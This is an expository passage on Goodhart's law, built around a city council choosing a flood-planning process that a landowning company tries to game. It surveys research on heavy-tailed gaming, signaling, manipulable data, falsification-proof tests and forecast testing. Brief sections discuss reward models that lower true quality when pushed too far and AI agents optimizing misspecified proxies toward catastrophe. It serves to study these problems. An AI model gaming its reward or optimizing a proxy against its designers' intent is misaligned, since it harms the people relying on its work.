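The two papers can label the same case differently. When quality is evenly spread and gaming follows a power law, the correlation turns negative, which is strong by the first definition, but expected quality ends at 0.5, which is weak by the second. The table below uses the second set of definitions.

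| Tail of quality | Tail of gaming | Relation between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Light | Independent | No Goodhart |
| Light | Lighter than exponential | Independent | Benign |
| Light | Heavy | Independent | Weak |
| Heavy | Heavy | Independent | Depends on which tail is heavier |
| Normal | Normal | rs above −1 | Benign |
| Normal | Normal | rs equal to −1 | Weak |
| Normal | Normal | rs below −1 | Strong |
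| Exponential | Power law | Worse entrants game more | Strong |

Majka and El-Mhamdi's main advance was to drop the assumption that gaming and quality are independent. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the benign result when both are normal, but they assume that quality varies more than gaming, which keeps 1 + rs positive. The cases above with s = 2 and s = 3 violate that assumption. Under their own formula, expected quality then stays at zero or falls without limit, so light tails alone don't guarantee the benign result.

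They also report that a negative correlation between gaming and quality raises the expected quality of those who clear a given high bar. This result depends on holding the bar fixed. A negative correlation narrows the spread of scores, so fewer entrants clear the bar and the selection becomes stricter. The council chooses from a fixed number of applicants, and in that case a negative correlation usually lowers the winner's expected quality. With s = 0.5, moving r from 0 to −0.4 lowers it from 2.24 to 2.18.

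In the last row of the table, lower-quality entrants tend to game more, and the expected quality of those who clear the bar falls towards zero, its minimum, as the bar rises. It falls faster if gaming has a lighter tail, which Majka and El-Mhamdi present as a contrast with the independent case. This contrast too depends on measuring strictness by the height of the bar. It disappears if we measure strictness by the share of entrants who clear the bar. Once the bar is high enough, cutting that share tenfold cuts their expected quality tenfold, whatever the tail.

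The correlation between quality and gaming can fail to show the danger of selecting the highest scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which gaming has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, so r is zero. Its distribution differs only in its tails, which are heaviest for the worst entrants. As selection gets stricter, the expected quality of those selected goes to minus infinity.

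Dependence between quality and error can also cause trouble when the best entrants are the most honest. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal, entrants within one standard deviation of the average have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and everyone else has no error. The highest scores then go to middling entrants with large errors, while excellent entrants' scores merely equal their quality. Kwa and colleagues say the winners' expected quality approaches zero as selection gets stricter. It actually approaches 1, because the better middling entrants need less error to reach a high score. With either limit, stricter selection soon stops helping, whereas it would have helped indefinitely if the excellent entrants had been as error-prone as the middling ones.

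How much these limits matter depends on the size of the field. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where both tails are heavy, the harm appears only when the selector takes fewer than about one candidate in four million. In their example with evenly spread quality, it appears at a much larger selected share. They derive a rough rule from that example: the selected share should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and quality in the whole field. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 would justify taking roughly the top half, and taking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal model, a correlation of 0.9 gives the winner of a field of 100 an expected quality of 2.26.

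A simulation of a recommendation algorithm shows that a measure can correlate strongly with the true goal and still select a poor version. The simulated user's tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm shows, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the highest score on the true goal was 56,539.

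Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures. If the council averaged nine scores that entrants gamed independently, s would fall from 3 to 1, and the winner's expected quality would rise from 0.79 to 1.77. But a company that pays to improve one score will probably pay to improve the others as well, which would make averaging much less effective. Another option is to cap the score so that no trick can add more than a fixed amount, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap also hides exceptional entrants if true quality is itself heavy-tailed.

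### How much a criterion has to convey

So far the council has chosen from a fixed field. A capable agent can also search for new ways to score well. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine such an agent as an advanced AI system and ask how much a designer would have to tell it for the result to be safe. The agent pursues a proxy, a stand-in for what the designer wants.

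Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The first is an agent that acts without any information about the world or the designer's wishes, like a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and lies there. It does little damage. The second knows the world perfectly and pursues an arbitrary goal. It is likely to do far more damage, because it has the skill to rearrange the world to achieve that goal. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold V, set between these baselines.

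They prove that a proxy can keep the expected result at or above V only if it carries at least this many bits of information about the designer's wishes:

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

Here v is the average value of pursuing the best arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. The expression in square brackets, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as good outcomes become rarer. The quantity p is the highest chance that a fully capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The designer doesn't know which good outcomes will be possible, so has to describe roughly 1/p of them for the agent to have one it can reach.

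If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or just under 300 kilobytes. That is small for a data set but large for a written criterion, since a page of 3,000 characters holds at most about 24,000 bits. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes. These much larger, illustrative figures have not been measured, and the conclusion that a safe proxy is out of reach depends on them.

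The theorem also has strong assumptions:

- The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another.
- What the designer wants is independent of what turns out to be possible.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- Only outcomes count, and the way the agent reaches them doesn't.
- The agent knows its environment and maximizes the proxy fully.

The first assumption fits the flood programme badly, because a council that dislikes one flooded hospital will dislike another. Marklund and colleagues relax it by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, but one group's value still gives no information about another's. They also recommend updating a proxy as one learns, which a city can do by revising its criterion.

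Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. No matter how few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that budget lets the agent do better than the best uninformed policy under some limited amount of optimization pressure. In this result, the agent weighs its proxy score against a penalty for moving away from a mixture of uninformed policies. Under low pressure the penalty dominates, so the agent stays close to that mixture. The result requires some of the best uninformed policies to turn out better than others, since otherwise even good information couldn't improve the choice among them.

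This means that a criterion can be too crude for an unlimited search and still be worth using. It doesn't show that every poor proxy helps at low pressure, or how much pressure is safe. The loophole example has the same pattern, with 100 applicants giving a better winner than 10 or 10,000. The council could limit pressure by capping what sponsors spend on their bids, or by drawing the winner at random from the top group.

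### What past data can reveal

To choose a safe level of selection, the council would need to know something about the tail of its score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because the true goal is unobservable and so is its difference from the measure. This is too pessimistic about the ordinary range of scores. If other cities had used the same score and later floods had shown how well 50 of their processes reasoned, the council could estimate the correlation between score and quality with a standard error of about 0.14 or less, which is precise enough to tell a useful score from a perverse one in the middle of the range.

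The council could also look at the scores alone. Kwa and colleagues did this for reward models, which score the outputs of language models during training. They sampled tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but they could still be harmful because they may depend on quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in an earlier experiment that pushing up such scores too far lowered true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely reason. Random sampling could also miss high-scoring texts that a determined search might find. Kwa and colleagues searched for such texts and found only modest gains, but there were more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

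Rare loopholes are hard to detect even when the council can see gaming directly. If one applicant in 1,000 has a loophole, a sample of 100 past applicants will include none about 90% of the time. The council would need roughly 3,000 clean cases to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (2015) describes the same shortage of data in insurance, where a contract covered losses above 50 million Danish kroner and the data contained only seven such losses.

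Statisticians can extrapolate further if they assume that the tail has a regular shape. The Hill estimator measures how heavy a tail is by dividing each of the k largest values by the next largest value and averaging the logarithms of the results. A small k gives a noisy estimate, and a large k includes values that don't belong to the tail. With 100 past entrants and k = 10, the standard error is about a third of the true value, even for a perfect power law. If the chance of exceeding x fell as 1/x³, estimates of the exponent between about 2 and 8 would be unsurprising. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri, 2025) gives a method of choosing k with guarantees for finite samples, but the guarantees apply only to tails already known to behave roughly like a power law.

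The probability that the next draw will exceed every earlier one is 1/101 when averaged over all possible samples of 100, but it may be higher or lower given the sample the council actually has. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can learn this second probability to within a small percentage error for every distribution, so the council needs an assumption about the distribution's shape. The paper's proof for a closely related problem uses pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples but differ by a factor of 7/5 in the probability of something new. The problem is easier for power laws than for some light-tailed distributions, so a council would do better if it already knew that the distribution's tail was heavy.

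Underestimating how heavy the tail is would also be worse for the council than overestimating it. An overestimate will make the council select too gently and miss some quality, while an underestimate may lead it to give ten years of flood planning to whoever found the loophole. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) develops estimates for this kind of situation, which limit the probability of being too optimistic about the tail. Such an estimate still describes only the entrants in the data. If those entrants were competing for small grants, it may be a poor guide to the tail of a field that includes a company with a million to spend.

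## Can a test be designed so that faking quality does not pay?

So far we have assumed that entrants decide how much to game before the council announces its rule. Real entrants would read the rule first and then decide how much to spend on meeting it. The council may therefore be able to find a rule under which a low-quality entrant loses more by faking quality than it gains.

### Signals that cost a poor entrant more

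*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic version of this idea. An employer can see applicants' education but not how productive they will be. In Spence's example, some applicants have a productivity of 1 and others 2, and education changes neither figure. An amount of education y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises pay by 1. That is worth the cost to the more productive group if y* is below 2, but to the less productive group only if y* is below 1. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education, so the employer is right to expect higher productivity from applicants who have it.

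If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Even a signal that works can be wasteful. Setting y* at 1.9 separates the groups no better than setting it at 1.1, but costs the productive group more.

Suppose the council requires a public trial, in which each entrant works through old flood decisions and publishes all its evidence and reasoning. Each day costs the university institute's panel 100,000. The landowning company controls a worse panel, which has to hire outside help and so spends 200,000 a day. The trial seems to meet Spence's condition, but Spence's applicants all gain the same amount from the higher wage, whereas the company would gain 50 million from control of the flood programme and the institute perhaps 2 million in fees and reputation. Even if finishing the trial guaranteed the mandate, the institute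 would drop out at 20 days and the company's panel only at 250. Any trial lasting between 20 and 250 days would therefore attract the worse panel and drive away the better one. A trial's cost deters the worse entrant first only if that entrant's cost is a larger share of its expected gain than the better entrant's is.

*Inequality, Lobbying, and Resource Allocation*, by Esteban and Ray, models a government with a similar difficulty. It wants to give a limited number of licences to the most productive applicants, but lobbying costs wealthier applicants less. Applicants may lobby hard because they would use the licence productively or because they are rich, and even an honest government can't tell which. Spreading wealth more equally improves the allocation if it goes far enough, though small steps can make it worse. More productive applicants in this model have more reason to lobby because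 they gain more from a licence. The company's gain comes from its land, so good reasoning gives it no extra reason to compete.

The council could look for a signal that requires entrants to give up control instead of money. For example, it might make every entrant let an outside body draw the members and choose the witnesses. The institute would lose little by agreeing, but the company would lose much of what makes the mandate worth 50 million. This works only as long as the company can't influence the outside body.

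### Using the data less than the council will want to

When some entrants exaggerate much more than others, a high score may come from high quality or from skill at gaming. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2022) ask how much weight a selector should put on such a score.

In their model the selector chooses an amount rather than a winner, so suppose for now that the council is deciding how large a budget to give one process. It wants the budget to match the process's quality, q. It sees data x and sets the budget at bx, where b is the weight on the data. The entrant also has a gaming ability, g. The more weight the council puts on the data, the more an extra point is worth, so the entrant inflates its data by bg:

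x = q + bg

Measure q, g and the budget from their averages, and let q and g be independent with a variance of 1. Frankel and Kartik also allow the two to be correlated and the data to be more or less easy to manipulate. The council's loss is the average squared gap between budget and quality. Since bx − q equals b²g − (1 − b)q, this comes to:

loss = (1 − b)² + b⁴

Part of the loss occurs because gaming makes the data less informative, and the rest occurs because the council doesn't make the best use of the data it has.

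| Weight on the data (b) | Loss from blurred data | Loss from poor use of the data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

A naive council would study old data from a time when nothing depended on the score, find that x equals q, and set b at 1. Entrants would then game so much that the council would do no better than if it had ignored the data. If it re-estimated the weight from the new data, it would get 0.5. Entrants would game less in response, and the next estimates would be 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73. The weights settle at about 0.68, the solution of b³ + b = 1, where the council's best estimate, 1/(1 + b²), equals the weight it is already using.

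The council can do better by committing in advance to a lower weight. Minimizing the loss gives 2b³ + b = 1, or a weight of about 0.59. Because a weight near 0.68 already makes the best use of the data, a small cut from there hardly harms that use but noticeably reduces gaming. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best committed weight is always below the self-consistent one, even if quality and gaming ability are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, the best committed weight is at least about 79% of the self-consistent one, however easy the data are to manipulate.

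Once the entrant has submitted its data, the council has a reason to change the weight. The entrant gamed less because it expected a weight of 0.59, so the best weight for its data is now 0.74. The council could cut its loss from 0.29 to 0.26 by switching, and could defend the switch on the grounds that it makes the decision more accurate. But entrants who expect the switch will game more from the start, and the council will end up back at a weight of 0.68 with a loss of 0.32.

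In this example the promise reduces the loss by only about 9%. It can reduce it far more when better entrants are worse at gaming. In one extreme case, the self-consistent rule is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the committed rule is almost perfect.

Competition between selectors makes the promise harder to keep. Frankel and Kartik give the example of colleges that use test scores. A single college that underused the scores would admit worse students than its rivals and would barely change how much applicants prepare for the test. Similarly, if many cities used a common score to choose deliberative processes, a single city that underused it would choose worse processes and barely change how entrants behave. A city with its own criterion and a valuable mandate is in a better position, because entrants will adapt to what it does.

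### A stricter standard and a second chance

Frankel and Kartik consider only rules in which the decision rises linearly with the data. In slides on the same work, they note that other rules can typically do better. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) look for the best test of any form when the selector must approve or reject a single entrant. The entrant can secretly alter what goes into the test, as car makers did with software that cut emissions only under test conditions.

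One of their illustrations has quality spread evenly between −3 and 2, and the selector wants to approve entrants above 0. Raising the apparent quality by a distance d costs an entrant γd/(1 + d), as a share of the value of approval, where γ measures how costly faking is. The best test depends on γ:

| Cost of faking (γ) | Working standard | Pass rate of good entrants | Pass rate just below 0 | Pass rate at −1 | Value compared with a perfect test |
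|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 2.5% | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 5% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 8% |

When γ is 2, the council can set its working standard at 1 instead of 0. An entrant of quality 0 would have to spend the whole value of the mandate to fake a quality of 1, so no entrant of lower quality tries.

When γ is 1.3, even the highest possible standard is not enough to deter faking. An entrant just below 0 could reach it by spending 87% of the value of the mandate and keep the other 13%. The council therefore gives that entrant a 13% chance of approval for an honest result, which makes faking no better than honesty. Entrants further below 0 would have to spend more on faking, so a smaller chance is enough to deter them. Through these concessions, the council loses less than 2% of the value of a perfect test. When γ is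 1, the council also has to reject some good entrants, because if they all passed, it would have to give very poor entrants a chance too.

This arrangement burdens good entrants. If the council approved everyone who appeared to be above 0, an entrant slightly below 0 would need only a little exaggeration to pass. To deter faking, the council has to set the standard well above 0, and a good entrant that falls between 0 and the standard then has to exaggerate to reach it. When γ is 2, a panel of quality 0.5 spends two-thirds of the value of the mandate on looking like a panel of quality 1. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, in their model, the selector can't get the best result without inducing this exaggeration. A city would find this awkward to defend in public, since its test would require sound panels to mislead it.

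An honest result below 0 shows that the entrant is poor, so a council that saw it would be tempted to break its promise and cancel the entrant's chance of approval. If entrants expected this, they would fake. The council can avoid the problem by having a separate agency run the test and report only whether to approve. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that a selector who commits to the test gains nothing more by also committing to obey the result. The agency has to keep the underlying scores to itself, though, because a council that saw them could work out which approvals to overturn.

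The landowning company is a problem here too, because γ measures the cost of faking against the value of winning. If the other entrants have a γ of 2, one that values the mandate four times as highly has a γ of 0.5. With the standard at 1, that entrant would gain by faking its way up to the standard from anywhere on the scale. The council would have to design the test around the entrant that most wants to win, which would make the test less informative about everyone else.

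As faking gets easier, the test's value shrinks in proportion. When faking takes no effort, no test of this kind gives the council any information, because every entrant will imitate whatever result gives the best chance of approval. The council can then only approve everyone or reject everyone, depending on the average quality of the field. A council that scored online forums by participation would be in this position if a forum's operator could create convincing fake participants with no effort.

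### What detection adds

The council may be able to find out how much an entrant has faked. Perez-Richet and Skreta examine the ideal case, in which the council learns the exact amount. If it could also commit to rejecting any entrant caught faking, it would select perfectly. Without that commitment, it may still approve an entrant that has faked a little, because the entrant is probably good.

A borderline grade can solve this. Suppose that 30 of 100 entrants are good and 70 poor, and that a wrong approval does as much harm as a right one does good. Each sponsor decides how often to fake before it knows which kind of process it has. Without faking, the test gives these grades:

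| | Excellent | Borderline | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good entrants | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Poor entrants | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The borderline group is half good and half poor, so the council is only just willing to approve it. Any faking would add poor entrants, and the council, knowing this, would reject the whole group. A sponsor that fakes therefore gains some excellent grades but loses every borderline approval. With these numbers it can't gain overall, even if faking is free. The council can be sure of 20 good entrants, which gives it two-thirds of the value of a perfect test. A pass-or-fail test would have no value to the council, because sponsors would fake until half of those who passed were poor.

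Adding more grades improves the result further. When quality has two levels and entrants can only fake upward, Perez-Richet and Skreta's best test always gives the selector at least half the value of a perfect test. A real detector would miss some faking, which would weaken the threat to devalue the borderline grade.

The council might also want a rule that gives entrants no reason to fake. *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) describes such rules. Under them, the chances of success at any two scores never differ by more than it costs to fake the higher score from the lower one. Such a rule selects somewhat less accurately than one that allows faking. But when a large fake costs relatively little compared with a series of small ones, every entrant is better off under it, and the loss of accuracy can be very small. The case for such a rule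 is strongest when the selector cares about the entrants' costs or about wider harm from faking. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite a scandal over manipulated liver waiting lists in Germany, after which organ donations fell by 20% to 40%. A city that gives a process binding power also depends on residents' trust, and the risk of losing it is a strong argument for accepting a little less accuracy.

### When a better score leads to more gaming

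The council could also try to make its score harder to game. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that this can backfire, depending on how scores turn into rewards. If scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms, a partial improvement increases gaming when scores differ mostly because of their gameable part. This happens because people's trust in the score rises faster than the opportunities for gaming shrink. If a fixed number of places go to the highest scorers, average gaming always falls.

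The benefit of gaming can differ between a market and a ranking. Let the score be q + a × (g + effort), where a is how much the gameable part counts, effort is how much work an entrant puts into gaming, and q and g again have a variance of 1. A market that pays for expected quality puts a weight of 1/(1 + a²) on the score, so a unit of effort earns a/(1 + a²). In a ranking, the benefit depends on how far a unit of effort moves an entrant's score relative to the standard deviation of scores, and that ratio is a/√(1 + a²).

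| How much the gameable part counts (a) | Market's weight on the score | Reward for gaming when scores set prices | Reward for gaming when rank decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The last two columns are in different units, so only changes within each column can be compared. Cutting *a* from 3 to 1 raises the reward for gaming by two-thirds when scores set prices, but lowers it by a quarter when the outcome depends on rank.

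A contest for a single mandate is the ranking case with one place to fill. If the council is certain to appoint the top scorer on fixed terms, making the score harder to game should reduce gaming. But the council might use the score to decide how much money or authority the winner gets, or whether to appoint anyone at all. A more trusted score would then make winning worth more, and the warning about prices would apply again. Less gaming doesn't always mean better selection. Gans and Kominers find that, for some patterns of prizes, gaming helps sort the candidates.

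When the council ranks entrants, underusing the data by shrinking every score does not reduce gaming. Multiplying all the scores by 0.59 leaves the order, the winner and the incentive to game unchanged. To weaken that incentive, the council has to make the chance of winning rise less steeply with the score. Li and Qiu (2026) show in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* that when many entrants compete for one prize, a planner should randomize among some of the near-equals at the top. Under winner-takes-all, these entrants put a lot of effort into overtaking rivals who are almost as good. The gain in Li and Qiu's model comes from reducing that effort, because all entrants can inflate their signals equally easily and the best one would have won anyway. A council that cared only about quality would need a different reason to randomize, such as large differences in gaming ability.

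### What the selector has to know and want

All these rules require the council to know how widely gaming ability or the cost of faking varies. Suppose it commits to a weight of 0.59 because it believes that gaming ability has a standard deviation of 1. If the true figure is 2, its loss is 0.65, compared with 0.46 under the best weight for that case. If the true figure is 3, the loss is 1.26, and the council would have done better to ignore the data. Frankel and Kartik also assume that the variance is finite, but it would be infinite if the gains from gaming had a heavy enough tail. Because past data contain little information about rare loopholes, the council would be wise to choose a lower weight than its best estimate implies. Spence's employer can correct its beliefs after hiring people and learning how productive they are. The council would have few such chances, since it fills a single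 mandate for ten years and serious floods are rare.

The models also assume that the selector wants quality. Sometimes a selector also values gaming ability, because a process that is good at attracting attention might also be good at persuading residents to take part. In the example with variances of 1, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the council values, the council should commit to using the data more than the self-consistent rule does. A worse case is a councillor who wants the company to win and could propose a 100-day public trial, which would look rigorous but would drive out the institute.

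Finally, the selector in these models announces the test and the entrants take it as given. The landowning company could instead lobby for a longer trial, offer to pay for the testing agency or hire its staff. It would rationally spend far more on this than on any single score, because a favourable test would help it again when the mandate came up for renewal. Commitment only partly protects against this. It lets a council refuse to change the test after the bids arrive, but it also binds the council to anything the company helped to write into the test beforehand.

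## Can a track record tell knowledge from strategy?

The council could ask every entrant to predict events on the river, then wait for the outcomes. Because entrants can't control those events the way they can polish a bid, a record of past predictions looks like the hardest criterion to fake. A process with no knowledge of the river should at least be unable to earn a good record. But forecasts don't show how a process would decide who pays for a wall, and a sponsor that forecasts carefully on trial may stop once it has power.

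Serious floods are too rare for anyone to build a track record of predicting them, so suppose the council scores forecasts of a more common event. Every evening for a few years, each entrant announces the probability that the river will pass a warning mark the next day.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its forecasts imply. On the days for which it announced 30%, the river should pass the mark about 30% of the time, and the same should hold for every other number it uses. To measure this, the council can group the days by forecast and average the gaps between forecast and frequency:

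calibration error = sum over all forecasts d of (n(d)/T) × |a(d) − d|

Here T is the number of days, n(d) is the number of days with forecast d, and a(d) is the share of those days on which the river passed the mark. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will have a small error in the long run.

A weaker test shows how an ignorant forecaster might pass. Suppose the council checks only that the average forecast is close to the overall share of days on which the river passed the mark. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a forecaster who keeps a running total of forecasts minus events. The forecaster announces 50% when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative and 0% when it is positive. After the first day the total is always 0.5 or −0.5, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual frequency.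 The forecaster therefore passes without knowing anything about the river, even though every forecast after the first day was 0% or 100%.

A calibration test would usually expose this trick, because it checks the 0% days and the 100% days separately. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can pass the test, whatever the river does, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals rejected their paper many times on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

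The forecaster needs the randomness to guard against the worst case. Suppose a river passes the mark exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A forecaster with a fixed rule would always be off by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster draws its forecast at random, the river's level can depend on the odds of the draw but not on the result.

Hart proves Foster and Vohra's result by treating forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the river:

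1. Suppose the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including any odds the opponent used to randomize. Each evening it could work out the true probability and announce it, rounded to the nearest number on a fixed list. Over enough days, the frequencies would come close to the forecasts.
2. Every strategy of the opponent therefore has a reply that keeps the expected calibration error small.
3. With a fixed list of forecasts and a fixed number of days, both players have finitely many strategies and can randomize among them. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to such games. It implies that if every strategy of the opponent has a reply that achieves a certain expected result, then one randomized strategy achieves that result against all of them.
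4. The forecaster can use this one strategy without knowing anything about the opponent, and so without knowing anything about the river.

The third step is surprising because having a good reply to each opposing strategy doesn't generally mean that one reply works against them all. Here it does, because the players can randomize and have finitely many options. Hart also shows that with N possible forecasts, N³ days are enough to bring the expected error down to 1/N. For example, ten possible forecasts and 1,000 days guarantee an expected error of at most 10 percentage points. The proof doesn't give the forecaster's strategy, but researchers have since found simple ones.

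### Why a cleverer test fails too

The argument relies only on the fact that someone who knew the true probabilities would pass a calibration test. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the same problem affects a very wide class of tests, and Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni later extended the result.

In the general theorem, a forecaster announces a theory, meaning a probability for every possible sequence of events. The council's test uses the theory and a finite run of data to pass or fail the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster who announces the true theory passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever that theory is. Then for any positive δ, an ignorant forecaster can draw a theory at random from a distribution that gives it at least a 1 − ε − δ chance of passing, whatever events occur. For example, if true experts pass at least 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can guarantee a pass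 rate as close to 95% as it likes.

In *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) prove in a few lines that a forecaster who doesn't know the true theory can have almost the same guaranteed chance of passing a test as one who does. Let V(P, ζ) be the probability of passing when the true theory is P and the forecaster draws the theory it announces from a distribution ζ. A forecaster who knew P could announce it and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. A minimax theorem then lets one reverse the order of choice, so some single ζ passes with at least almost that probability for every P. The theorem requires the set of allowed theories to include all mixtures and limits of its members, as the set of all theories does, and the test to end after a fixed time. The forecaster has to know the test, but the test's other details don't matter.

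*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example that needs no minimax theorem. The council writes down a benchmark, which is its own probability for every possible sequence of n days. An entrant passes if it gave the sequence that occurs a higher probability than the benchmark did. Suppose the benchmark gives each of the eight possible three-day sequences a probability of 1/8. An ignorant entrant picks one sequence at random, gives it zero probability, and gives each of the other seven 1/7. It passes unless the sequence it picked occurs, so its chance of passing is 7/8. Over n days the chance is at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is over 99.9% for ten days.

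The entrant barely beats the benchmark, since 1/1,023 is only about 0.1% more than 1/1,024. The council could stop the trick by demanding a wider margin, such as ten times the benchmark's probability. If the benchmark were right, nobody would then have more than a 10% chance of passing, but a true expert would fail too. The council can keep ignorant entrants out if it is willing to turn away some experts who are right, and it has to decide which ones.

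### Restricting the theories

One way to make that choice is to accept only certain kinds of theory, a set Pomatto calls a paradigm. A paradigm is testable if some finite test nearly always passes an expert whose theory is true and in the set, while each strategy an ignorant forecaster could use nearly always fails the test under at least one theory in the set.

Pomatto proves that this is possible exactly when some weighted average of theories in the set is very far from every theory in the set. The council uses this average as its benchmark. If the data followed the average, hardly any forecast from the set would beat it, so every strategy would probably fail. Because the average is a mixture of theories in the set, each strategy must also be likely to fail under at least one of those theories.

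For example, the council might accept only theories in which the river has the same chance of passing the mark every day, independently of other days. This set is testable. But an expert might be unsure whether the daily chance is 10% or 20%, and give each even odds. If the council allows every statement of this kind, the set includes all its mixtures, and an ignorant entrant can again pass any finite test that rarely rejects true experts.

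The council may also exclude the expert it most needs. If a new dam upstream is changing the river, a hydrologist who forecasts a changing probability will fail automatically. If the daily chance really is constant, the council could estimate it from old gauge records without any entrant's help, as Olszewski and Sandroni point out for simple sets of this kind. Pomatto finds much larger testable sets, such as all theories that are far enough from a chosen benchmark. To use such a set, the council has to be sure that the benchmark and everything near it are wrong.

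Even a testable set gives limited protection, because an ignorant strategy need only fail under one theory in the set, and that theory may not be the true one. Pomatto argues that the test will still deter ignorant forecasters if they judge each strategy by its worst case and lose something when they fail. The landowning company could gain 50 million and has little reputation to lose, so it might well risk failing the test.

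### More data and harder computations

Olszewski and Sandroni prove that if entrants announce only the next day's forecast, an ignorant forecaster can avoid rejection however long the trial lasts. Some tests do expose ignorant forecasters when the data are unlimited, but they require each entrant to submit a complete theory at the start, including what they would predict after events that never happen. Such a test might reject a theory on Tuesday because of what it predicts for Thursday if the river rises on Wednesday.

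*Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that the ignorant forecaster can also, with high probability, avoid rejection by these tests for any number of periods it chooses in advance. If its mandate lasts ten years, the company could choose that period and would be unlikely to be rejected before the mandate ends.

Sandroni and Shmaya study exchangeable theories, in which the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect a sequence's probability. Daily forecasts are enough to expose an ignorant forecaster if entrants are restricted to these theories and the data are unlimited, but neither remedy works alone. Because the test needs unlimited data, the city would have to wait forever for the result.

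The theorem also doesn't account for how much computing an ignorant forecaster must do. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009), Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra construct a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster can reliably pass only by solving very hard computational problems. Such a test protects the council only while those problems stay hard for everyone who might enter. Simple procedures can still fake calibration, so the council would need a test built around a hard problem, and there may be no such problem in forecasting the river.

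### A tester with beliefs of its own

The impossibility theorem judges each test by its worst case. A council that already has some idea of what the river is like can do much better. *An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020) illustrates this with a simple test. An expert passes if they announce a chance of at least 50% and the event happens, or a lower chance and it doesn't. If the true chance is p, a true expert passes with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. In the worst case p is 50%, and the expert does no better than a fake who guesses.

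Suppose instead that the council believes p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A true expert then passes three-quarters of the time on average, and a fake half the time. If the council initially gives even odds that an entrant is fake, one failure raises the probability that the entrant is fake to two-thirds. Silva gives this probability as three-quarters, which appears to be a slip. If the council asked 100 such questions and required 63 passes, more than 99% of true experts and fewer than 1% of fakes would meet that standard.

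These figures depend on the council's belief about p. If the true chance is always close to 50%, even a true expert passes only slightly more than half the time. If the river almost never passes the mark, anyone can score well by always predicting that it won't. The figures also assume that the fake knows no more than the council, whereas Silva's main result concerns a fake who learns from other people. The priests at Delphi, for example, may have given good advice because of what they learned from the rulers of many lands who consulted them. In Silva's model, such an expert attracts clients and uses their information to make good predictions, which attract more clients. Under some conditions, the expert's reputation lasts forever.

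This fake's advice is good, so the council might not mind at first. But because the advice depends on other people's knowledge, it could get much worse after the contest. For example, if the company's panel had been relying on figures that the university institute published during its own bid, it would no longer have them once the institute lost and stopped publishing.

### Rewarding sharpness

Calibration ignores how much a forecaster tells the council. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event. Lower is better. It splits into two parts:

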